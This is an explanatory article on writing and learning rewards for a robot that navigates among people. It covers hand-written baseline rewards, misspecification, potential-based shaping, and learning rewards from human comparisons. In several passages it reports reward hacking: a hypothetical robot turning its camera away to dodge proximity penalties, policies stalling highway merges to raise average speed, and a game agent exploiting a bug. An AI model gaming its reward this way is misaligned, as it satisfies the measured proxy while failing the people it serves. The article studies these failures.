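# Aligning robot rewards with human preferences when rewards cannot be fully written by hand

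## What are a robot's reward, its baseline objective and people's preferences?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each step the program receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the program to make the total reward as large as possible. Engineers use this method to train robots to walk, handle objects and find their way through buildings. Someone has to supply the rule that determines the reward, but for a robot that works around people, nobody can write down everything the rule should cover.

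A person who watches two recordings of a robot can usually pick the better one, and a program can also infer a reward from many such choices. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two independent papers from 2011. Some researchers now write a simple reward by hand for the part of the task that is easy to state, and learn the rest from people's choices.

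The example throughout is a delivery robot that has to take a parcel to a door at the far end of an office corridor where people walk, wait and talk.

### How a robot learns from rewards

The corridor's *state* at any moment is where the robot is and how fast it is moving, where the door is, and where each person stands or walks. The robot's sensors capture only part of this. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) tested several reward functions in a simulated corridor. Their robot received its own position, speed and heading, the position of its goal, and the positions of people within five metres, but no information about where those people were going.

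The robot responds with an *action*. In *SPLC*, a method for steering robots through crowds (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), each action is two numbers, a forward speed and a turning speed, which the robot sets at every step. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A *trajectory* is a full recorded run, from the start until the robot arrives, crashes or runs out of time, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory.

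The *reward function* is the rule that gives the robot a number for each step. Soualhi and colleagues started with a simple one that gives +10 for reaching the goal and −10 for a collision, either of which ends the run. At every other step, the reward is the number of metres the robot has moved closer to the goal, which is negative if it has moved away.

Adding up these numbers over a trajectory gives the *return*. Usually later rewards count for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted return is

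r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Soualhi and colleagues set it to 0.99. At that setting the +10 for arriving is worth about 6.05 if the robot arrives at step 50 and about 4.5 if it arrives at step 80, so discounting alone already favours a quick delivery.

In *deep* reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the robot wanders at first. The training program runs the policy repeatedly in simulation, adding some randomness to the actions so that the robot tries moves it would not otherwise make. It then adjusts the weights slightly so that actions that led to a higher return than expected become more likely and actions that led to a lower one become less likely.

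*Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025), a survey of more than 100 works, describes the common pairing of an "actor" network, which picks the actions, with a "critic" network, which estimates the expected return from a given state onwards. In an older family of methods, a single network estimates the return of every available action, and the robot takes the action with the highest estimate. That works best when there are few actions, and the motion can be jerky. Soualhi and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Each training run took ten million steps and, with the plain reward, about two hours.

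This procedure measures success only by the return. If something that matters to people has no effect on the return, training will not favour it, except by luck. The reward function is also not used after training. The network alone then controls the robot as it drives down the corridor, with whatever behaviour the reward encouraged.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the delivery would be 1 when the robot reaches the door and 0 at every other step. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*. It is close to a plain statement of the task, but it is hard to learn from. An untrained robot that moves more or less at random will hardly ever reach a door fifteen metres away, so nearly every run ends with a return of 0, which gives the training program no basis for choosing between sets of weights. Even when a run succeeds, the 1 at the end doesn't show which of the fifty or so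 steps before it helped.

A *dense* reward gives an informative number at most steps. With the progress term of Soualhi and colleagues, a step that brings the robot ten centimetres closer to the door is worth +0.1, and an equal step away is worth −0.1. The training program can therefore tell good steps from bad ones from the first minute, even in a run that fails.

As Chen and colleagues recount, early crowd-navigation systems used rewards that were zero almost everywhere, and learned inefficiently. Later ones added a term for distance to the goal. This gave the robot more frequent feedback, but relying heavily on distance can produce unnatural or short-sighted motion. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general problem. Making a sparse reward easier to learn from, which researchers call reward shaping, often means rewarding things that usually accompany success but have no value of their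 own. In navigation, getting closer to the goal is one of those things. When a group blocks the direct path, the sensible move may be to back up and go around, but the distance term penalizes every step away from the goal.

In practice, designers mix the two kinds. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) trained a navigating robot with a one-off reward for reaching the goal and one-off penalties for colliding or running out of time. They also gave it a small penalty for every moment that passed, and further penalties for jerky motion and for paths that crossed themselves.

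### The easy part and the hard part of the corridor

Reaching the door quickly without hitting anyone is easy to write as a reward, because a simulator can measure distance, time and contact. Kabir and Mysorewala found a reward for arriving, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for coming uncomfortably close to a person in every work they surveyed. In *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a doctoral thesis at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Marta (2025) observes that most robot tasks come with a predefined goal of this sort, such as reaching a waypoint. A *baseline reward* is a hand-written reward for the part of the task that is easy to state. Papers also call it a baseline objective, a proxy reward or a prior reward. For the corridor robot, the baseline reward can be the +10, the −10 and the progress term.

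Suppose two colleagues are talking across the corridor, one at each wall. The robot can drive between them and arrive at step 50, or wait for an opening behind one of them and arrive at step 54. Under the baseline reward, arriving is worth 6.05 at step 50 and 5.81 at step 54, and the discounted progress term also favours the quicker run. Training therefore pushes the robot to drive between them, although most people who work in that corridor would prefer it to wait. A similar problem arises when a robot comes up close behind someone before overtaking, because the baseline reward gives no penalty if there is no collision.

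The simulated corridor gives some idea of the size of the effect. With the plain reward alone, the robots of Soualhi and colleagues came, on average, within 0.16 or 0.19 metres of a person at the closest point of a run, depending on which of two network designs they used. Both figures cover only the runs in which the robot reached its goal, and both are far inside the 0.45 metres that researchers on personal space call "intimate" distance. (The robots were not especially good at the easy part either: they collided with someone in 27% and 38% of runs.)

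To penalise a robot for driving between people who are talking, the program that computes the reward must first recognise a conversation. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that needs to know whether two people are in conversation in order to pass politely between them. Their positions alone are not enough to tell, since two people standing a metre and a half apart may be friends talking or strangers waiting for the lift.

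The right behaviour also depends on the robot's task. Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which politeness matters less than getting there. They also suggest that a delivery robot should arguably keep further from people than a robot that guides them.

People's preferences about personal space are hard to write into a reward by hand, but researchers have tried. Kabir and Mysorewala list several works with hand-written penalties for intruding on a group's space. Soualhi and colleagues compared a penalty whose shape depended on each pedestrian's heading with one that depended only on distance. With the heading-based penalty, the robots showed no clear habit of avoiding one side of a person, and their time within 0.45 metres of people was still split almost evenly between front and back. The distance-only penalty kept them further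 away overall.

A person who watches the robot pass between two people who are talking, and then watches it wait, can say which was better without stating any rule about conversations. Francis and colleagues make a similar distinction for evaluation. Task success is often measurable, whereas politeness often needs a human judge, and researchers often define comfort by how people react. de Heuvel and colleagues collected such judgements systematically. They asked 31 people to compare 25 pairs of recorded robot runs in each of three viewing formats, which gave 2,325 answers. Each request for a comparison is called a *query*. These judgements are easy to give but not always stable. When the same person saw the same pair in a different format, the two answers agreed only 67% to 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

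### Names for what can go wrong

The *true objective* is what the people concerned want from the robot, and no one has written it down in full. In the corridor it includes a delivered parcel, an undisturbed conversation and nobody startled from behind, and probably a few things people will think of only after seeing what the robot does. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, treat it as a reward function that exists but that nobody can observe. This idealisation makes the mathematics easier. Marta's thesis disputes part of it, on the grounds that a single reward number cannot capture most human goals.

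A *preference reward* is a reward that a program learns from people's comparisons of robot behaviour. If people keep choosing the recordings in which the robot waits for the talkers, the learned reward should eventually give low numbers to steps that take the robot between the talkers.

A hand-written reward can differ from the true objective without doing any harm. Doubling every number in the baseline reward, for example, would not change the best way down the corridor. A *specification error* is a difference that changes which behaviour is best. The corridor baseline contains one, because it gives the route through the conversation a higher return than the route around it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make this test precise by comparing the policy π̂ that does best on the written reward with the policy π* that does best on the true objective. If J(π) is the average return of a policy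 π under the true objective, the written reward is misspecified when J(π̂) < J(π*). Even perfect training on that reward would then produce a robot that serves people less well than the best policy could.

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores highly on the reward function but badly on the true objective. An error in the reward makes this behaviour possible. Suppose the corridor robot is penalised for being near people, but only those in its field of view, as in one of the rewards used by Soualhi and colleagues. In their main tests the simulated robot sees in every direction, so this limit causes no problem. But a robot with one forward camera might learn to turn the camera to the wall whenever it squeezes past somebody, and so score highly while still passing close to people.

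### Three ways to supply the reward

Engineers can write the corridor robot's entire reward by hand. They draft it, train the robot, watch what it does and revise the reward, a cycle known as *reward engineering*. Soualhi and colleagues did this for personal space, drawing on proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another. To the plain reward, they added a penalty for being near a simulated pedestrian, which shrinks with distance. The robot's average closest approach to pedestrians in the corridor rose from under 0.2 metres to about 0.7.

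Designers can also write none of the reward by hand and have the robot learn all of it from people. Kaufmann and colleagues survey this setting, in which human feedback is the only source of information about the objective. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the older term for the part that relies on comparisons is preference-based reinforcement learning. In this setting, the comparisons have to convey the whole objective, including that the robot should go to the door.

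The remaining option, and the subject here, is to write a baseline reward and learn the rest. Marta, Holk and colleagues at KTH described this approach in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Engineers design the baseline objectives beforehand, and the robot's trainers ask for people's attention only where it matters most. Others have since combined the two parts differently. de Heuvel and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the hand-written navigation reward (0.8) and the preference reward (0.2). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a learned *correction term* to the baseline, so that people's comparisons can override it where it is wrong.

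These options can overlap. Chen and colleagues learn their entire reward from comparisons of segments, but a program makes the comparisons instead of a person. It checks which segment had a collision, which made more progress towards the goal and which spent more time dangerously close to pedestrians. The content of the learned reward therefore comes from three criteria that the researchers wrote by hand.

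## Why is it so hard to write a robot's reward by hand?

Researchers often call it infeasible to write a complete reward for a robot that works around people, but "infeasible" covers four different difficulties. Designers cannot list every situation the robot will meet. They cannot measure some of the things people care about. They must decide how much weight to give each term, usually with little to guide them. They must also predict what behaviour will result when training maximises the weighted sum. Each difficulty needs its own evidence, because a better sensor, for example, may help with measurement but not with choosing the weights.

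Much of that evidence comes from self-driving cars, for which researchers have published many rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training driving policies by reinforcement learning. They devised eight "sanity checks" for rewards, several of which need only the reward function and some arithmetic. They studied ten of the papers closely, but only one described its learning problem thoroughly, so they had to write to the other teams for the details.

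### Situations nobody listed

A reward function covers only what its designer thought of. For a car, Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and various effects on people outside it. One of their checks is whether the reward omits any outcome that people care about. If it leaves out comfort, a violent ride earns the same reward as a smooth one, and may earn more if harsh acceleration saves time. Knox and colleagues treat a missing term as a warning sign in the preprint and as a fault in the reward in the journal version (2022).

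The omission was still common a few years later. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found nine driving papers that left comfort out of the reward entirely. They also found no reward that changed with the driving context, such as the region or the weather. (Their sample includes some of the papers that Knox and colleagues had reviewed, so it is not a wholly fresh test.)

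The corridor robot has the same problem. A designer who has planned for the two colleagues talking may not have planned for a fire drill or someone up a ladder. Each new case needs a new reward term or an exception to an old one.

### Outcomes nobody can measure

Knox and colleagues tried to write three terms of a driving reward themselves to see how hard it is to turn an idea into a number. Progress was harder to score than it looked. The fraction of the route covered averages 0.5 both for a taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway and for one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The researchers would much rather use the service that cancels. The value of a halfway drop-off depends on things the car is unlikely to know, such as whether a passenger going to a drug store needs urgent medicine or a snack.

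Passenger experience was even harder to measure. A driver who brakes late can frighten a passenger even if the stop is safe. Surveys after each ride would be biased and possibly intrusive. Whether the passenger uses the service again might be a better measure, but the researchers did not settle on one.

The designer of the corridor robot would like to measure how much it annoys people, but simulated people do not feel annoyance when they are interrupted. The designer has to use a substitute, such as the robot's distance from people.

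*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes three ways such substitutes go wrong. A designer may use a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed on the road instead of average journey time. The designer may also measure the right quantity too narrowly, as when a city monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion into local streets. Or the designer may include all the right quantities but weight them wrongly.

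### Weights between terms

Even if the designer has a complete list of terms and can measure them all, they come in different units, such as seconds, metres, collisions and interrupted conversations. Designers usually multiply each term by a weight and add up the results, but Abouelazm and colleagues found no intuitive guidelines for choosing the weights, and most of the papers they reviewed simply added the terms together. One paper avoided weights by ranking its objectives in strict order of importance. That method needs a hand-tuned threshold for each objective, and it cannot treat two objectives as equally important.

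Two of the sanity checks show how bad the weights can be. The simpler one compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone involved would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues had enough information to calculate both returns for nine of the rewards, and seven of them gave the crash the higher return. This can happen when the reward for getting halfway is larger than the collision penalty. A crash can also get a higher return than waiting behind an obstacle, if the small penalties for making no progress add up to more than the penalty for crashing.

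The other check asks how much risk the reward makes acceptable. Let p be the proportion of drives that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. At one value of p, driving and staying parked have the same average return G:

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

If the car succeeds more often than that, training favours driving. The calculation leaves out discounting. It also applies to the corridor robot, whose baseline reward is +10 for arriving, −10 for a collision and +1 for each metre of progress. With the door fifteen metres away, a successful run earns 25, a crash halfway earns 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, and standing still earns 0. The baseline passes the simpler check, since a crash scores below standing still. But the break-even success rate p is only 1/11, so this reward favours setting off even if the robot crashes in almost ten runs out of eleven, or about once every nine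 metres driven.

Knox and colleagues compared nine driving rewards with rough estimates of how often human drivers crash. Even the strictest reward would have allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply.

This leniency exists because a robot that still drives badly may learn to stay put and never improve if the penalty for collisions is too large. Knox and colleagues reply that how bad a collision is does not depend on how well the robot currently drives. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value during training.

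They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the reward's terms can be added without weights. Governments already do this for deaths. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Pricing an interrupted conversation would mean asking people what they would pay to avoid one.

### What maximising the sum produces

Suppose the corridor robot starts five metres from the door. It moves one metre per step, earns 1 for each metre it moves closer and loses nothing for moving away. The designer wants the robot to drive straight to the door, which earns 5. But a robot that steps forward and back ten times earns 10 without getting anywhere, and it can continue until time runs out. Each individual reward looks sensible, since moving towards the door is good, and the mistake appears only when the rewards are added up.

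In an early experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres (1998, quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on reward shaping). The error persists in driving rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues describe it as a major problem that many of these rewards measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car can earn reward while moving away from its destination.

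Experts make mistakes of this kind even on very small problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to write a reward for a simulated creature on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, and could eat only when not thirsty. The whole reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

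When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the participants wrote a reward whose best policy did the task properly, but only 47% of the rewards still worked when food and water were in opposite corners.

The participants thought aloud, so the researchers could see why. Most of them (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and chose numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking is reasonable, but under these numbers the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at most steps, because walking to the food risks a run of −1s. The group included seven undergraduates, so some participants were arguably not experts. But they had to choose only four numbers, and a robot that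 works among people needs far more.

A reward may also work with one policy and fail with a more capable one. Pan and colleagues tested this in four simulated settings (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game). They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained neural networks of very different sizes on them, and scored the results on a separate "true" reward. In one setting, the program controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true reward mainly favored short journeys, but the flawed one used average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

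In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size. The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so the two can agree well on ordinary behaviour and still diverge under stronger optimisation. With the other four flawed rewards, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. One of these rewarded the video game's plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks trained on it also scored more points in the game, although some learned to use a bug that kept the plane frozen safely at the start.

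These experiments date from 2022 and none involved a robot among people, so we can infer little from the rate of five in nine about robots in corridors. The merging example matters more, because an engineer who tested that reward with a small network would have seen acceptable driving and had no warning of what a larger network would do.

### A repair that protects only what the designer wrote

The back-and-forth loophole has an exact remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to speed up learning without changing the best policy. Their answer, *potential-based shaping*, starts by giving every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

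F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For the robot five metres from the door, let the potential be minus the distance to the door, and take γ = 1. A step from five metres to four earns −4 − (−5) = 1. The step back earns −5 − (−4) = −1. Ten round trips now earn 0, and driving straight to the door still earns 5.

The method works because the intermediate potentials cancel. Over a run of T steps, each is added once and subtracted once, so the discounted extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run starts and where and when it ends. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever a run ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). Every run from the same starting point then gets the same total extra reward, so the extra reward cannot change which run is best.

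Klassen sets out the same argument for single actions. Q(s, a) is the best return available after taking action a in state s, and shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action stays the best. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues proved the converse, that any change to the reward other than rescaling or this kind of shaping can make the best policy worse in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

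Designers of driving rewards had mostly not used this result. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed rewarded behaviour that only tends to accompany good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They examined eight of these papers closely, and none separated such hints from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that the hints were safe.

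The corridor baseline shows how much the guarantee helps. Its progress term already subtracts for retreating, so the robot gains almost nothing by going back and forth. But a robot that crashes halfway keeps the 7.5 it has received, which is partly why so many crashes are acceptable under this reward. If the progress term were in potential-based form with γ = 1, every run would receive the same bonus of 15, including one that ends in a crash or runs out of time. Only the +10 and the −10 would then affect the comparison, and the robot should set off if it arrives in more than half its runs. The shaping would no longer distort the stated objective, but under that objective the robot should still set off even if it crashes in nearly half its runs.

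Shaping also cannot add something the objective leaves out. Suppose the designer tries to protect the two people talking by lowering the potential by 3 whenever the robot is between them. With γ = 1, the robot loses 3 on entering the gap and gets 3 back on leaving it, so the best route still goes between them. To make the robot wait, the designer has to change which policy is best, and potential-based shaping cannot do that.

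### Trial and error

Reward engineering is mostly trial and error in practice. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done the same. Trial and error catches obvious failures, which may be why Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving work.

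But a reward tuned in this way may suit only the training set-up in which the designer tested it. Booth and colleagues checked this by training ten hungry-and-thirsty creatures with each of 5,196 reward functions and ranking the rewards by how well the creatures did the task. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12. When they changed the whole algorithm, using a smaller set of 107 rewards, the agreement was between −0.08 and 0.25. One reward led to an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over the course of training with one algorithm, but 107 steps with another.

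The 30 experts had the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. The study's design partly explains this, because participants could win a bonus for how well their own reward and algorithm performed together, and had no reason to write a reward that would work elsewhere. The ranking experiment does not have this weakness, although it covers only one small task. For robots, it suggests that engineers who change the learning algorithm should not expect their carefully tuned reward to keep working.

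Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to specify the task and another to help the algorithm learn. They also see their results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than a complete definition of it.

### Are ordinary people really so bad at it?

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*) found that people without AI training are no worse at writing rewards than at stating goals. In the study, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a set of blocks being stacked and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. After each video, they specified the behaviour twice, once by ticking the facts that should be true at the end and once by filling in a table of scores for actions.

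Participants got 21 of 45 reward tables right, but only 8 of 45 goals. Many had ticked facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it later puts down. In a follow-up, the researchers marked in the videos when each fact stopped being true, and five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In another version, 15 people got ten right with each method. A separate group of 15 had to pick, from three videos, the behaviour that a given goal or reward would produce. They chose correctly 42 times out of 45 for goals and 41 times for rewards.

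This is good evidence against assuming that goals are easy to specify and rewards are hopeless, but weaker evidence that people can write rewards, because 53% of the reward tables in the main study were wrong and the samples are too small to show that the two methods are equally good. Writing rewards also took nearly twice as long as specifying goals and felt like more work, and 87% of participants found goals easier.

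The tasks also leave out most of what makes a corridor difficult. Each involved six or seven facts and four or five actions, all listed on the screen, so nobody had to think of a missing situation or find a way to measure anything. Every action had a predictable result. The participants had also just watched the behaviour they were supposed to specify, whereas the designer of a corridor robot has no such video for most of the situations the robot will meet. Rani and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary and warn that they may not hold in more complex settings. For robots among people, the most useful finding may be that participants were much better at picking out the right behaviour on video than at specifying it.

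### A more orderly way to write rewards

Replacing trial and error with a better procedure might help. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes one that people without expertise could follow. The designer lists everything the task should achieve, then keeps asking why each item matters until only basic objectives remain. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction", for example, both come down to saving time. The designer then finds a way to measure each basic objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds.

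This usually produces too many measurements for a reward, and many overlap. The designer draws a diagram of which measurements affect which others, and an algorithm picks the least demanding set that covers them all. A measurement is covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered. If a robot's speed and distance alone determined whether it startled someone, the reward could use those two and leave out startling.

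The program learns the weights of the reward's terms by asking a person to choose between two hypothetical outcomes, such as a trip that is a minute shorter and one that is smoother. Each answer rules out every set of weights that would have implied the opposite choice, and the program picks questions whose answers will rule out a large share of the remaining sets. The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms, and only slowly with the precision required.

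Shi and Knox report no experiments, so the case for their method rests on its logic. The method deals most fully with the weights, which designers now mostly guess. It also helps designers look systematically for missing objectives, though it cannot show that the list is complete. It assumes that every basic objective has a measurable stand-in, and where none exists, Shi and Knox suggest breaking the objective into smaller parts. Stand-ins can be rough. For avoiding collisions, they propose peak acceleration, which is also high when a car brakes hard to avoid one. If the reward uses speed and distance in place of startling, the designer is again rewarding things that usually go with a good result, which was the problem with the driving rewards.

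The procedure also depends on reliable answers. Once an answer rules out a set of weights, later questions cannot restore it, so one mistaken choice can permanently exclude the right weights. This is a real risk, given how often people's choices changed with the viewing format in the study by de Heuvel and colleagues.

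## How do comparisons of robot motions become a reward?

The usual way to learn a reward from comparisons of robot motions is to train a neural network, which does not require a list of reward terms. The network takes what the robot observes and does at each step and returns a number. A program adjusts the network until its numbers fit people's choices. A mistaken answer adjusts the network in the wrong direction, but later answers can correct the error.

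*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this method into deep reinforcement learning. It built on systems that handled robots with about four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and extended the method to robots with dozens.

### The loop

For the corridor robot, one round of training would go like this:

1. The robot drives down the simulated corridor using its current policy, and the program records the runs.
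2. The program cuts short segments out of the runs and picks pairs of them to show.
3. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, calls it a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program drops the pair.
4. The program adjusts the reward network to fit all the answers so far.
5. The program trains the policy on the network's reward, and the robot drives again.

People have to keep comparing clips throughout training because the robot's behavior keeps changing. At first it moves almost at random and seldom gets near the two colleagues who are talking, so the early answers contain nothing about conversations. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the answers at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the network learned only part of the goal from these early clips, and some of the resulting players learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so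 they repeated the same rally indefinitely.

The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score them because the comparisons were more consistent. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and paid contractors took three to five seconds to answer each query. The network learned more per answer from longer clips, but these took longer to watch, so the researchers used the shortest clips that people could follow without first having to work out what was happening. To save human effort, they also favoured pairs for which several copies of the network made different predictions.

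### From answers to numbers

To fit the network, the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let R₁ be the sum of the network's rewards over the first segment and R₂ the sum over the second. The model gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

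The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal sums give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the first segment's sum rises further above the second's. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings determining the chance that one beats the other.

The program then measures how badly the network predicted each answer, using the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

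Here y is 1 if the person chose the first segment, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 if they called it a tie. Suppose the robot waits for the talkers in the first segment and drives between them in the second, and the network's sums are 2.0 and 1.0. Then P = σ(2.0 − 1.0) = 0.731. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the person prefers the segment in which the robot waits, and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if they prefer the other.

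Training changes the network's weights to reduce the total loss over all the answers. Each answer pushes the two sums apart or together with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the network gave to the person's choice. In this example, the expected answer pushes them apart with a strength of 0.269, and the unexpected answer pushes them together with a strength of 0.731. A tie also pushes them together.

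Under this rule, a single wrong click can distort the network considerably. If the network's sums differ by 10 and the person picks the option with the lower sum, the loss is about 10, and the program changes the network to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. This limits the loss from a single answer to −ln 0.05, or about 3.

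### What the answers leave open

If the program adds a constant c to the reward at every step, the sums for two segments of k steps each both rise by kc. The difference between the sums doesn't change, and neither does any predicted answer, so no number of comparisons between segments of equal length can determine c.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step does no harm if every run has the same length, because all the returns rise equally. But runs often end early, when the robot arrives or crashes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a small grid where each step has a reward of −1 until the robot reaches a goal. The best policy is to go straight to the goal. If the reward per step is +1 instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, yet comparisons of equal-length segments fit both rewards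 equally well. In their experiments on grids, the standard method performed very badly until they corrected for this problem.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks. When a simulated robot fell over, for instance, the run continued with a penalty. They also shifted the learned rewards to have an average of zero. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes another remedy, which is to treat a finished run as continuing forever with a reward of 0 at each step. This gives the other rewards a fixed zero point.

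The scale of the reward is also partly arbitrary. A more general version of the model is P = σ(β(R₁ − R₂)), where β measures how reliably people choose the segment with the higher sum. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged. The standard formula sets β to 1, so the consistency of people's answers determines the scale. If 73% of answers favor the clip in which the robot waits, the best-fitting gap between the sums is 1.0. At 90% it is 2.2, and at 99% it is 4.6. If every answer favors that clip, no finite gap is large enough, and the gap keeps growing until something else in training limits it.

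The scale of the preference reward hardly matters to a robot that learns from that reward alone, since rescaling it leaves the best policy the same. The scale does matter when the preference reward is combined with a baseline reward. Suppose the baseline return is 0.4 higher for driving between the talkers than for waiting, and the program weights the baseline reward by 0.8 and the preference reward by 0.2, as de Heuvel and colleagues did. The baseline then adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 in favour of driving through. If 73% of answers favour waiting, the preference reward adds 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 in favour of waiting, and the robot drives through. If 90% of answers favour waiting, the preference reward adds 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44, and the robot waits. The people in both cases may dislike the interruption equally and differ only in how carefully they watched the clips.

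Researchers can remove this effect by rescaling the learned reward to a fixed spread. Christiano and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the video games, and noted that they could have adjusted other training settings instead. When the learned reward is added to a baseline reward, however, the chosen spread determines how many metres of progress an interrupted conversation is worth, and the people in the corridor have not been asked about this trade-off.

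The constant can do more damage. If it adds 0.5 to the preference reward at every step, the weighted sum rises by 0.1 per step. A robot that waits just outside the door can then collect up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 in discounted reward, while the weighted reward for going in is only 0.8 × 10 = 8. With no time limit, the robot earns more by waiting, so it never delivers the parcel. A negative constant makes the robot hurry, and if the constant is large enough, the robot does better by crashing to end the run.

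*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what unlimited answers could reveal about a reward. If people compare pieces of every length, and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known β, the answers determine the reward of every step that can occur, including its constant and scale. If people compare only complete runs, potential-based shaping remains undetermined. This is harmless, even after adding a baseline, because shaping does not change which policy is best. The rewards of steps that cannot occur in the training environment also remain undetermined, which is more of a concern for a robot that moves from a simulator to a real corridor.

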